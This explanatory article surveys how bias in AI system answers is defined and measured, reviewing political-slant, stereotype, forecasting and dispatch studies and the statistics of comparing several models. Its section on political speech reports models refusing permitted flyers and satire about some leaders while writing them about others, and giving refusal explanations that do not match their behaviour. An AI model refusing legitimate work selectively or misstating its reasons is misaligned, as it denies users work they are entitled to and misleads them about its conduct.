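# Detecting and correcting bias across several AI systems, and whether human reviewers can do it

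## What bias in an AI system's answers is, and why a single answer rarely shows it

A large language model (from here on, a model) is a program trained on large amounts of text that writes answers to questions. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek run on such models. People use a system, which combines a model with its developer's instructions, search tools and filters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with OpenAI's products. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing and web access.

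Many people now ask several AI systems the same question and compare the answers, hoping that any one system's bias will stand out. How well this can work depends on what the bias is, the standard used to measure it, and how much of it the systems share.

Bias, in the sense used here, is a systematic departure of answers from a stated standard, in a consistent direction. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, explains that random error can distort any one result but balances out on average, whereas bias does not balance out. Bias requires no motive, so a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms heavy is biased. People who disagree about the standard will disagree about the bias. The philosopher Kelly (2022), in *Bias*, treats objectionable biases as systematic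 departures from objective norms, and also examines the "perspectival character" of accusations of bias. For example, whether a newspaper looks biased to a reader depends partly on what the reader already believes.

### How bias gets into the answers

Developers build a model in stages, and bias can enter at each. In pre-training, the model learns patterns from an immense quantity of text, much of it from the internet. It also learns the stereotypes and false statements in that text, as *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and developers' choices about which text to sample and which to filter out add further distortion. The model picks up ordinary human errors of judgement too. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) reports that models gave answers consistent with known cognitive biases in 17.8 to 57.3% of the judgement and decision situations tested.

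Describing a bias as an error may not stop a model from showing it. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (2026) found that ChatGPT and the Chinese model Qwen showed loss aversion (weighing a loss more heavily than an equal gain) even when the prompt explicitly described it as a bias. The stronger the bias in the scientific report they were given, the stronger the bias in their answers. Because the reports were part of the prompt, these results only suggest what might happen in training.

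After pre-training, developers refine the model, often by rewarding answers that human raters prefer and penalising the others. Raters who lean one way teach the model to lean that way too, and raters who like to hear their own opinions confirmed teach it to agree with its users. But this stage doesn't account for all the bias. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers answers about politicians, countries and companies, found the same broad patterns in models that had not yet had instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tuned models had a somewhat smaller average bias, 0.346 on the study's scale compared with 0.432 for untuned ones.

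Bias can also come from the parts of the system around the model. Companies write standing instructions that users normally do not see. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) mentions Anthropic's use of such prompts to steer models away from subjective political questions. A system with web access also writes partly from the pages its search returns, and if those come mostly from one country's newspapers, the answer will probably rely on them whatever the model learned in training. The user sees only the finished text and cannot tell whether a given sentence came from training, instructions or search results.

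### Four kinds of bias and the standard each needs

A reference standard is something outside the AI systems that can be used to judge their answers, such as a settled outcome, an original document, or a rule of equal treatment. People use "bias" to mean four rather different things, and a standard that reveals one may be useless for detecting another.

*Unequal treatment of groups* calls for a rule about which differences between people should count. In the usual test, called a matched-pair test, a tester asks the same question twice with one detail changed, such as a name or a political party, and compares the answers. If the detail should not matter but the answers consistently differ, the model has broken the rule. Sometimes, though, the detail should matter. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) give the example of the compulsory draft in the United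 States, which applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives the same answer for both sexes would be wrong. Across ten models and 16,000 questions, they found that existing methods of reducing bias may backfire on such questions.

A matched-pair test also measures only one idea of equal treatment. Suppose a model ignores names but marks down applicants with career gaps, and women in the applicant pool have more gaps. The model passes the name test and still invites fewer women. Schwartz and colleagues explain that US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is when a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a group. Whether disparate impact should count at all is now in dispute. In June 2026, the US Justice Department announced an opinion that the federal guidelines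 on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race.

*Political or national slant* is bias in text that favours one side of a contested question by what it says, omits or stresses. An answer on a border dispute can be slanted simply by using one government's name for the territory. Judging slant requires a standard for what an even-handed answer would look like. Symmetry could serve as part of that standard. A reviewer can ask for the best case for a tax rise, then for the best case against it, and check whether one answer is fluent and the other full of reservations.

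*Consistent over- or underestimation* is the easiest kind of bias to define, because a true value exists even if nobody knows it yet. The International Organization for Standardization's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) defines bias in laboratory measurements as the difference between the expected test result and the true value, a definition that carries over well to AI systems. In practice, an "accepted reference value" stands in for the true value. It may come from scientific theory, certified experimental work or expert consensus. Where none of these is available, the standard allows the mean of a specified population of measurements. This last substitute is unsuitable for judging AI systems, because using the average of several systems as the reference hides any error they share.

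*Selective omission or framing* can mislead even when every sentence is true, as when a summary of a drug trial reports the benefit but leaves out the side effects. Omissions are hard to detect from the summary alone, so a reader has to check it against the original document or a list, drawn up beforehand, of what a complete answer must contain. Framing is harder to identify. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user who asks what share of the budget schools should get, and a system that avoids the question by stating the current share, 30%. Some readers will take that as an endorsement of the figure.

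The categories overlap, since omission is one of the most common ways to produce a slant. Identifying the category of a complaint still helps, because it determines what to check.

### Why contested questions have no agreed standard

No document or later event settles the right answer to a question such as whether abortion should be legal. Fisher and colleagues argue that full neutrality, the obvious fallback, is impossible because the midpoint between left and right is itself a political position, saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and even the case for neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance and civility. They say neutrality can still be approximated, and they compare eight techniques for doing so, including refusing to answer, setting out all reasonable views, and labelling an answer's bias openly.

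Other proposed standards conflict with some of these. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) holds that neutrality has no single measure and sets a separate standard for each type of question. When a user asks for the argument in favour of one position, it counts supplying that argument as neutral and refusing as a failure of neutrality. Fisher's group lists refusal among the ways to approach neutrality, but warns that refusing only one side's requests makes the system as a whole biased. A single refusal can therefore meet one standard and fail the other, and examining the refusal more closely won't settle which verdict is right.

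In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to treat neutrality as an empirical question rather than a philosophical one. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from people on both sides of an issue while keeping the two levels of approval equal. They asked 7,434 people in the United States to rate answers on 20 divisive issues. When the answer gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement, approval on the two sides differed by less than 5% on average.

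That is an advance because it gives a tester something to count. But the issues were deliberately questions of value ("do you favor carbon taxes?"), not of fact, and approval shows what readers will accept, not what is true or complete. Both sides could approve an answer that leaves out something neither knows. Anyone who calls an answer to a contested question slanted has to say by which standard, and should expect some informed people to reject that standard.

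### Bias belongs to a pattern of answers

Even with an agreed standard, one answer is poor evidence of whether a model is biased. Models give different answers to identical inputs, so part of any answer is chance. Fisher and colleagues note that a model could be neutral on average and still give a biased answer in a particular case. A badly biased model will also often give answers with nothing wrong in them.

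An invented example shows how much evidence it takes. An employer uses a model to decide whom to invite to interview. It processes 200 applications under one set of names and 200 of the same quality under another, and invites 58% of the first set (116 people) and 46% of the second (92). The gap is 12 percentage points. To judge it, one needs the standard error, the typical size of the gap that luck alone would produce. Treating the two sets as independent samples, it is

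√(0.58 × 0.42 / 200 + 0.46 × 0.54 / 200) ≈ 0.050,

or about 5 points. The observed gap is about 2.4 standard errors. If names made no difference, a gap that large in either direction would turn up less than twice in a hundred such tests, so the employer has good reason to worry. With 20 applicants per set and the same percentages (as nearly as whole people allow), the standard error grows to almost 16 points and the gap is only about 0.8 standard errors. Luck would produce one like it more than four times in ten.

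The model turned down 54 of every 100 applicants in the second set and 42 of every 100 in the favoured set. If the names only ever hurt the second set, about 42 of those 54 rejections would have happened anyway, and bias caused the other 12. Nothing in a rejected applicant's letter shows which of these two groups the rejection belongs to.

A true matched-pair test detects a gap more reliably with the same number of applications, because each application is submitted twice, once under each name, so differences in quality cancel out. Only the applications whose outcome changes provide information about the effect of the name. Suppose 30 of the 200 applications get an invitation only under the first name and 6 only under the second. The gap is still 12 points, but it is now (30 − 6) / √(30 + 6) = 4 standard errors.

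Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, ran a large-scale test of this kind. They put names typical of Black women, Black men, white women and white men on 554 realistic résumés, with the same surname throughout, and had three models score how well each résumé matched 571 job descriptions. They then checked whether any group appeared in the top 10% for each job more often than chance would explain. White-associated names were favored in 85.1% of the race comparisons. However, the white names were also several times more frequent in ordinary text, a choice meant to mirror the US population, so the test does not fully separate the effect of race from that of a name's familiarity.

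Statistical strength and size are separate matters. In the invented example the second set's invitation rate is 46/58, or 0.79, of the first's. That falls just under the four-fifths mark which US enforcement agencies have generally regarded as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio would be the same with 20 applicants per set, when the evidence is next to worthless. (The mark itself may not last: Maurer (2026), in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’*, reports that the US employment regulator has proposed rescinding the guidelines that contain it.)

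Even a large sample of answers measures bias only under the conditions tested. *Contextual StereoSet* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) kept the stereotype in each question fixed and changed the place, year, tone and audience around it. In the most detailed part of the study, setting the scene in 1990 instead of 2030 clearly raised the rate of stereotyped choices in four of six models, by up to 9 percentage points. The questions asked what "most people would consider typical", so they may measure knowledge of stereotypes more than a tendency to act on them. Even so, a bias score from one wording is a weak guide to how a system will behave under another.

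### What comparing systems can reveal

For questions with a numerical answer, the situation of someone comparing systems fits on one line:

answer = truth + shared bias + own bias + noise.

Shared bias is the part of a system's bias that all the systems consulted have in common. Own bias is the part that the other systems do not have. Noise is the random variation between repeated answers from the same system. Chemists have long made a similar distinction when comparing laboratories. ISO separates the bias of a particular laboratory from the bias of the measurement method, which affects every laboratory that uses it.

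Suppose the true figure is 50, and a panel (several systems given the same question) returns 58, 62, 55 and 61, which average 59. This example ignores noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

| System | Answer | Distance from the panel's average | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | −1 | +8 |
| B | 62 | +3 | +12 |
| C | 55 | −4 | +5 |
| D | 61 | +2 | +11 |
| Average | 59 | 0 | +9 |

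Someone who does not know the truth can fill in every column except the last. They can see the spread around 59, which correctly shows that B runs higher than C, but not the error of 9 that all the systems share. Subtracting one system's answer from another's cancels out both the truth and the shared bias, so the differences would be the same if the truth were 59 and the systems had no shared bias. Asking each system the question twenty times would average out the noise but not the shared error. Similarly, if all four summaries of the drug trial leave out the same side effect, comparing them will not reveal the omission.

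How much of a system's bias counts as shared, and how much as its own, depends on which systems are compared. If a fifth system is added and gives the correct answer, 50, the average drops to 57.2. The fifth answer is then 7.2 below the average, further from it than any other, and a reader who distrusts outliers would discard the only correct answer. Researchers can measure how much error real systems share only on questions for which they have a reference standard, such as estimates whose true values are now known.

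## How the biases of current systems differ and where they coincide

In 2025 and 2026, researchers and journalists asked models from competing companies the same questions and compared the answers. Their results can help someone choose a panel of systems, since a second system adds little if it leans the same way as the first on the question at hand. But the results need careful reading, because two political tests published a few months apart in 2026 produced almost opposite results for OpenAI's models.

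### Two tests of political slant

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, describes a Washington Post test of six models. The newspaper asked each model more than two dozen questions on US politics, which researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written for an earlier study, and limited each answer to 30 words. A reporter marked whether each answer contained left-leaning positions, right-leaning positions or both. The Post also asked every question five times and had a small OpenAI model classify the answers. Its classifications matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

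In Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026), OpenAI's model offered only left-leaning arguments in about 80% of its answers, both sides in 17% and only right-leaning arguments in 3%. Google's model gave both sides in 93% and only the left's in 7%. Anthropic's Claude gave both sides in 57% and only the left's in 43%. Answers from Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, varied most, at 40% left, 27% both and 33% right. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 70% left. These percentages come from few questions. OpenAI's 3% was a single answer, so the gap between Claude's 43% and Grok's 40% is probably one question too.

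The second test, from Sweden, is *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026). It used 107 policy proposals, most of them from the online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. It combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a press release or a tweet, and worded each combination in a neutral, a favourable and an unfavourable way. This produced 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or 148,302 in all, run between July 30 and August 12, 2026. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded every text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with refusals counted separately.

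When the wording was neutral, OpenAI's model was by far the most even-handed of the six. In the table, "mostly" means at least half of the texts on an issue.

| Company | Model in the test Schaul describes | Answers with only left-leaning arguments | Model tested by Bruinsma and colleagues | Issues (of 107) with mostly neutral texts | Issues with mostly "only pro" texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
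| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 80% | GPT Chat Latest | 77 | 2 |
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | 70% | V4 Pro | 11 | 38 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31 | 21 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 40% | Grok 4.3 | 9 | 50 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43 | 27 |

Answer length probably explains much of the contradiction, since 30 words have room for only one argument and perhaps a reservation. Anthropic objected that Claude generally has more room for context when it discusses politics. But Gemini fitted both sides into 30 words nearly every time, so the limit does not force a one-sided answer, though it does show what a model leaves out when space is short.

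The tasks also differ. The Post's questions encouraged models to give an opinion, while a request to write a report on a proposal encourages them to describe it. When the Post asked about Citizens United, the Supreme Court ruling that loosened limits on corporate election spending, OpenAI's model answered that the decision should be overturned.

The two tests also score answers differently. In the Post's test, one right-leaning phrase was enough to move an answer from "left" to "both", while the middle grade on the Swedish scale is only for texts that are roughly balanced, merely descriptive or unclear. More importantly, "pro" on the Swedish scale means in favour of the proposal as worded, whether the proposal comes from the left or the right. The proposals include both a higher tax on capital and a lower tax on income. A model that argues strongly for both gets two "only pro" grades without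 leaning left or right, so the high counts for Grok and DeepSeek in the last column are not evidence of ideology.

Whether a position counts as left-wing or right-wing depends on the country. OpenAI's model endorsed single-payer health care, which is a left-wing position in the United States. In Sweden, health care is already publicly funded, and most parties accept that.

Finally, the two tests may have used different OpenAI models, because the company can attach the label "GPT Chat Latest" to a new model at any time. Both tests also accessed the models through services for software developers, so neither measured the ChatGPT app, which adds its own instructions. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings.

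Both results can therefore be right about what they measured. The Post's figure is more worrying for someone who wants a two-line verdict on an American controversy, while the Swedish result is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants a long background text. It is only somewhat reassuring because Gemini graded the texts, and Bruinsma and colleagues published before they had finished checking its grades against those of two people on a sample of 540 texts.

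### The shared lean and the exceptions

The two tests used the same version of Grok, and their results are consistent. In the Post's test, Grok gave far more purely right-leaning answers than any other model, though it still gave more purely left-leaning ones. The Decoder notes that it took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with Musk's public stance. In the Swedish test, Grok was the outlier on migration, crime and gender.

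Bruinsma and colleagues used the grades to score each model on each issue, from −2 (against the proposal) to +2 (for it). On requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.22 and the other five models averaged −0.03. On introducing a third legal gender, Grok scored −0.46 and the others averaged +0.83.

They also correlated the scores across all 107 issues, which shows whether two models rank the proposals in a similar order. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral each had an average correlation of about 0.8 with the other models. Grok's was 0.63, so it differed more from the rest in which proposals it favoured. OpenAI's model, at 0.77, ranked the proposals much as the others did but took weaker positions, so its scores were the furthest from theirs on average.

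Under neutral wording, none of the six models wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals, which included leaving the European Union and leaving NATO. The prompts partly explain this. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which comes close to requesting a one-sided text. But the models other than Grok even leaned on average towards two proposals that conflict, introducing a third legal gender and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79 for the repeal). This matters for anyone running a panel, because if every system argues for whatever proposal it receives, their agreement won't be evidence for or against it. Asking for the opposite case reveals this tendency, since the models argued against a proposal in 97 to 99% of texts when the prompt called it a bad idea.

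The comparison with Swedish parties is weaker evidence than it seems. All six models came out nearest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) concludes that the models often end up near the middle of Swedish politics, but this is partly an effect of the measure. Party positions can only be −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that scored zero on everything would be one point from every mild position and two from every strong one. It would therefore be closest to the party with the mildest answers, regardless of that party's politics.

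Other tests do find a common lean to the left. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on three political questionnaires, ten times each. On the best known, the Political Compass, 96.3% of the models landed in the quadrant for left-wing economics and libertarian social views. The study also tried ten different introductions to the questions with seven of the models. Differences between models accounted for at least 90% of the variation in scores, and differences between introductions for less than 2%.

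The economic half of that finding is solid, since results from the three questionnaires agreed closely, but the "libertarian" half is doubtful. The models' scores on the Political Compass's social scale had almost no correlation (0.03) with their attitudes to authority on a second questionnaire, but a strong one (0.72) with cultural progressivism. The scale seems to measure progressive values more than dislike of authority.

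Danish tests found a similar pattern in models' own political answers but a different one in their voting advice. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers*, an announcement of tests run in February and March 2026, describes how a team gave models from several families, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, the questionnaires that Danish election candidates fill in. Their answers placed all the models at the centre or to the left of it. The team then invented voters from real candidates' answers and asked chatbots which party each should vote for. The chatbots recommended the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the free-market Liberal Alliance far too often. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. A lean to the left would not produce these recommendations, so a model's own answers are a poor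 guide to the advice it gives.

### The dispute over how to test for slant

Much of the disagreement about political bias is about how to measure it. Questionnaires are easy to run and repeat, and their results can be compared between models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used them for those reasons, including a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center, but conceded that they oversimplify people's beliefs and cannot capture long conversations. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond partisan leaning*, warn that tests which give the model an invented persona or sort it into predefined ideological types may create artificial effects. Bruinsma and colleagues object that voters mostly ask a model for help with a task and rarely for its position. A model could score in the middle of a left–right scale and still write texts that favour environmental action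 on climate and harsh measures against gangs.

Sakhawat and colleagues also had their 26 models rate the political bias of 1,063 news articles. A model's questionnaire score did not predict its rating errors, which supports the critics of questionnaires. An editor who picks one "left" and one "right" model based on their questionnaire scores to check articles for slant has no evidence that their errors will offset each other.

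Realistic writing tasks also have a weakness, because somebody has to grade the texts, and sorting them into left and right may mislead. The Decoder argues that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding both sides would mean treating facts as opinions. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour when asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources. Some readers will call that balance fair and others absurd, and the score of 93% does not show which it is.

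Companies' own figures need the same scrutiny. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. Because that total includes recipes and computer code, the figure is a poor guide to bias in political responses. More usefully, the company found its models close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but moderately biased on emotionally charged ones, so a test made up of calm questions will miss this bias.

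### Prompt language and country of origin

In *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, Lim and Röttger (2026) tested how much American and Chinese models differ in political bias, and so how much diversity a panel gains by including both. They drew 60 political issues from American and Chinese news, half about each country, and built 36,000 writing prompts in English and Chinese. Two American models (GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3) and two Chinese models (DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3) answered all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the texts. The researchers chose it because it was the most accurate of six candidates when compared with human verdicts on 500 texts.

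On issues concerning China, the shares of favourable and critical texts were as follows (each adds the "mostly" and "only" grades together):

| Model | Favourable, English prompt | Favourable, Chinese prompt | Critical, English prompt | Critical, Chinese prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 31.3% | 33.4% | 17.9% |
| Llama-3.3 | 11.9% | 22.0% | 39.7% | 32.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.1% | 38.0% | 34.1% | 14.8% |
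| Qwen-3 | 12.8% | 39.0% | 27.1% | 10.8% |

The four models, American and Chinese, give broadly similar answers to questions about China in English. All four become more favourable to China when asked the same questions in Chinese, and testing them in only one language cannot reveal this shift. The American and Chinese models differ mainly in how far their answers shift.

Lim and Röttger compared the two effects using a measure of how far two sets of grades differ, with zero meaning they are identical. Changing the language produced an average difference of 0.066, and changing the model's country of origin produced 0.056. Language therefore mattered slightly more overall, but origin mattered more for most issues about the United States. In both languages, the Chinese models wrote more critically about the United States than the American models did. All four models are now old, so the general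 pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

*Do language models favor their home countries?* (Chang, Weener and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar mixture in four models' ratings of six world leaders. DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the other models did, especially in simplified Chinese, but it rated the French president, Emmanuel Macron, higher still. Mistral, a French model, did not favour Macron more than the other three did. All four models viewed Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy positively, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump negatively. If those shared ratings are wrong, comparing the four models would not reveal it.

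A country's restrictions on speech can affect what AI models will write for people elsewhere. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten jurisdictions (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). Five enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). All prompts were in English and sent from Australia. The models refused 34% of requests about jurisdictions that enforce such laws and 14% of requests about the others.

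*AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to write them against the Thai king, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Some models said they refused because of a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same flyer about a leader from the permissive group. The Board warns that such explanations don't reliably show why a model refused.

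When the models had to answer yes or no on whether to join a protest, they advised against it more often in the restrictive countries, but they tended to cite the danger to the protester, so a preference for autocrats is not the obvious explanation. The bias is also widely shared. The Board's summary lists Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as companies whose models criticise restrictive governments less readily. It omits xAI, whose Grok 4 Fast was also tested, which suggests that Grok may be an exception. A user who sees four systems refuse to write a flyer about the Thai king could conclude that they refuse political flyers in general. Requesting the same flyer about King Charles would correct that impression faster than trying the original request on a fifth system.

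### Forecasts, stereotypes and emergency calls

Language matters much less when models estimate probabilities. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as a person about to take an exam. Each model estimated the chance of the good outcome and, in a separate prompt, the chance of the bad one. The benchmark's score comes to

score = P(good) + P(bad) − 100,

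with both chances in per cent. The true chances must add up to 100, so any other total reveals an error even though nobody knows the true values. Half the score is the average overestimate per question.

Fourteen of the 16 models scored between +4.2 and +16.6. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) scored below zero. The widest gap was in scenarios about health habits, where GPT-5.4-mini scored +19.9 and Sonnet −10.2, a difference of 30 points. The score adds two estimates together, so the two models differed by about 15 points on a typical single estimate, which is enough to change a decision.

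Cho and Koshiyama's benchmark detects a tendency to overrate or underrate whichever outcome the question names. They call positive scores optimistic and negative ones pessimistic, but those labels don't fit the formula, which treats good and bad outcomes alike. A model that gave a 60% chance of passing and a 60% chance of failing would score +20, while an optimistic model that gave 90% and 10% would score zero. In the paper's breakdown, GPT-5.4-mini overrated both kinds of outcome, giving good ones an average probability of 57% and bad ones 56%.

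Most of the models share the tendency to overrate, so the members of a panel without the larger Claude models would probably all err in the same direction. The models differ mainly in how far they overrate. In a comparison of 17 models across six languages, scores varied 4.7 times as much between models as between languages. When a scenario stated the probability outright, every model repeated it and the bias disappeared. A model's score on one kind of judgement is no guide to its score on another. In a small pilot, most of the models leaned towards caution when asked how strongly they would recommend a course of action, but all of them gave more weight to opportunities than to risks when asked how significant each was.

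With stereotypes, too, some effects are common to most models and others appear in only a few. Basu and Chakraborty found more stereotyped choices in scenes set in 1990 than in 2030, and they also varied the tone and the audience. Presenting a statement as gossip raised the rate of stereotyped choices by 3 to 7 percentage points in five of six models. Describing the observer as someone unlike the subject raised it by 13 points in DeepSeek and 12 in Grok, but barely changed it in Claude Haiku 4.5. A panel of DeepSeek and Grok would miss this audience effect because both have it, but replacing either with Claude would expose it.

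The clearest evidence on when systems agree comes from police dispatch. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang et al., 2026) had 11 models assign emergency calls to one of five priority levels. The study used 15 pairs of transcripts, each in English and Mandarin. Most pairs differed only in whether the caller mentioned that a person looked Muslim or was Black, and the rest swapped a man for a woman. Each model classified every transcript 30 times, for a total of 19,800 classifications.

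For violence in progress, such as a stabbing or a hostage-taking, the detail changed almost nothing, with an average shift of 0.015 of a level. In ambiguous calls the average shift was 0.207, and all 34 shifts of half a level or more occurred in those calls. A buyer who compared systems only on clear emergencies would therefore find them all unbiased, but their agreement on those cases is no evidence that a panel will treat ambiguous ones fairly.

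In some of the ambiguous calls, the models shared a bias. When a man left a backpack in a subway station and walked off, nine of the 11 models gave the English call a higher priority if he looked Muslim. When a caller reported being followed home at night by a man, seven gave the English call a lower priority if the caller described him as Black, the opposite of what a simple theory of stereotypes predicts. Other shifts appeared in only one or two models. When a man was loitering near a monument, Claude rated the call 1.7 levels lower in English and 2 levels lower in Mandarin if he looked Muslim, while most of the other models' ratings barely changed.

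Averaged over all calls, DeepSeek, the most affected model, shifted eight times as much as Llama 4 Maverick, the least affected. Claude came second, but one loitering scenario accounts for more than half of its total, so the ranking could look quite different with a different set of 15 scenarios. The ranking did not separate Chinese models from American ones. Shifts linked to gender were about twice as large in Mandarin as in English, and shifts linked to race were about half as large, differences that the overall average hides.

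### Choosing systems for a panel

The choice of systems for a panel should depend on the question, and a system's brand or nationality doesn't reliably predict what it will add. Gab says it built its model, Arya, on "Christian values and conservative principles", but in the Post's test, half of Arya's answers contained only left-leaning arguments. On a Swedish policy question, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral will mostly rank the proposals alike, so a panel of two of them with Grok and an OpenAI model would show a wider range of rankings than all four together. On a question about China, asking two models in both Chinese and English will probably reveal more than asking four in English. For estimating a probability, pairing a larger Claude model with a model from OpenAI or Meta gives a fair chance that their estimates will err in opposite directions.

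A system does not correct the bias of other systems merely by differing from them. Grok's texts on migration are politically to the right of the other models' texts, but the Swedish study does not show that the correct position is halfway between them. A system that differs from the rest helps a reader see that a choice exists, but the difference does not show which choice is better.

All these measurements also go out of date quickly. The studies described here appeared within about 13 months of each other, yet they tested OpenAI models as old as GPT-3.5 Turbo and as recent as GPT-5.5. In July 2026, the Oversight Board published results for models that included a Claude version from August 2025, and it says the findings may not apply to updated versions. A company can also change how a model behaves without renaming the model. Lim and Röttger recall that DeepSeek at first answered questions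 about Tiananmen Square candidly and later began to refuse them. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than its earlier models on the company's own test, so a score for the older models would overstate the bias of the newer one.

Bruinsma and colleagues recorded the exact version and date behind every answer because they did not assume that a system with the same name would behave the same way later. Anyone relying on a published score should check which version it describes. If the version has changed, asking the current systems a dozen questions on the relevant subject, in the language and at the length the work requires, will be a better guide than an older ranking.

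## How many independent opinions a panel of systems contains

Systems that resemble one another tend to go wrong on the same questions, so five matching answers are weaker evidence than five independent opinions would be, and each further answer adds less than the one before. In most of the tests researchers have run to measure this, a panel of models carried about as much information as two or three independent opinions, even when it had nine members or more, and in one test it carried barely more than one.

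### Condorcet's jury theorem

The case for asking several voters goes back to a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of picking the correct one, and that the voters err independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

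If three independent voters are each right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With nine voters, this rises to 90.1%. By the same theorem, if each voter is right less than half the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury theorems*, distinguish two conclusions of such theorems: larger groups are more reliable than smaller ones, and huge groups are infallible. Both often rest on a premise about competence and a premise about independence. Independence requires that, on a question whose answer we know, learning that one voter missed it gives no clue about whether the next one did. Independent voters can still agree, since two accurate voters agree most of the time. Models trained on much the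 same text are unlikely to be independent in this sense.

### From correlated errors to effective votes

To measure the dependence, give two systems the same checked questions and mark each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If the systems' error rates are p₁ and p₂, their error correlation φ is

φ = (share of questions both get wrong − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance. If two systems each miss 30 of 100 questions and their errors are independent, they would both miss about 9 of the same questions. If they both miss 17, φ is (0.17 − 0.09) / 0.21, or about 0.38.

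A formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish turns the average φ into an effective number of votes, meaning the number of fully independent systems that would carry as much information as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of systems. It comes from asking how much the average of k error marks varies. If each mark has variance σ², that average has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k, because every pair of systems adds a covariance of φσ² to the total. The average of n independent marks has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the formula.

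| Systems in the panel | Effective votes if φ = 0.2 | if φ = 0.39 | if φ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.95 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

The bottom row shows 1/φ, the upper limit on the number of independent votes a panel of any size can contain. At φ = 0.39, increasing the panel from five systems to nine adds only about a quarter of an independent vote.

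Effective votes measure information, and the effect on accuracy can be even more disappointing. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, derives the accuracy of a majority of three voters who are all right with probability p and whose errors all correlate at φ, under a standard assumption about how errors overlap:

accuracy = p (p + φ(1 − p)) (3 − 2p + φ(2p − 1)) / (1 + φ).

With p = 0.7 and φ = 0.39, the majority of three voters is right 72.2% of the time. Three independent voters would be right 78.4% of the time, so the correlation removes about three quarters of the gain over a single voter's 70%.

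### Nine judges from seven families

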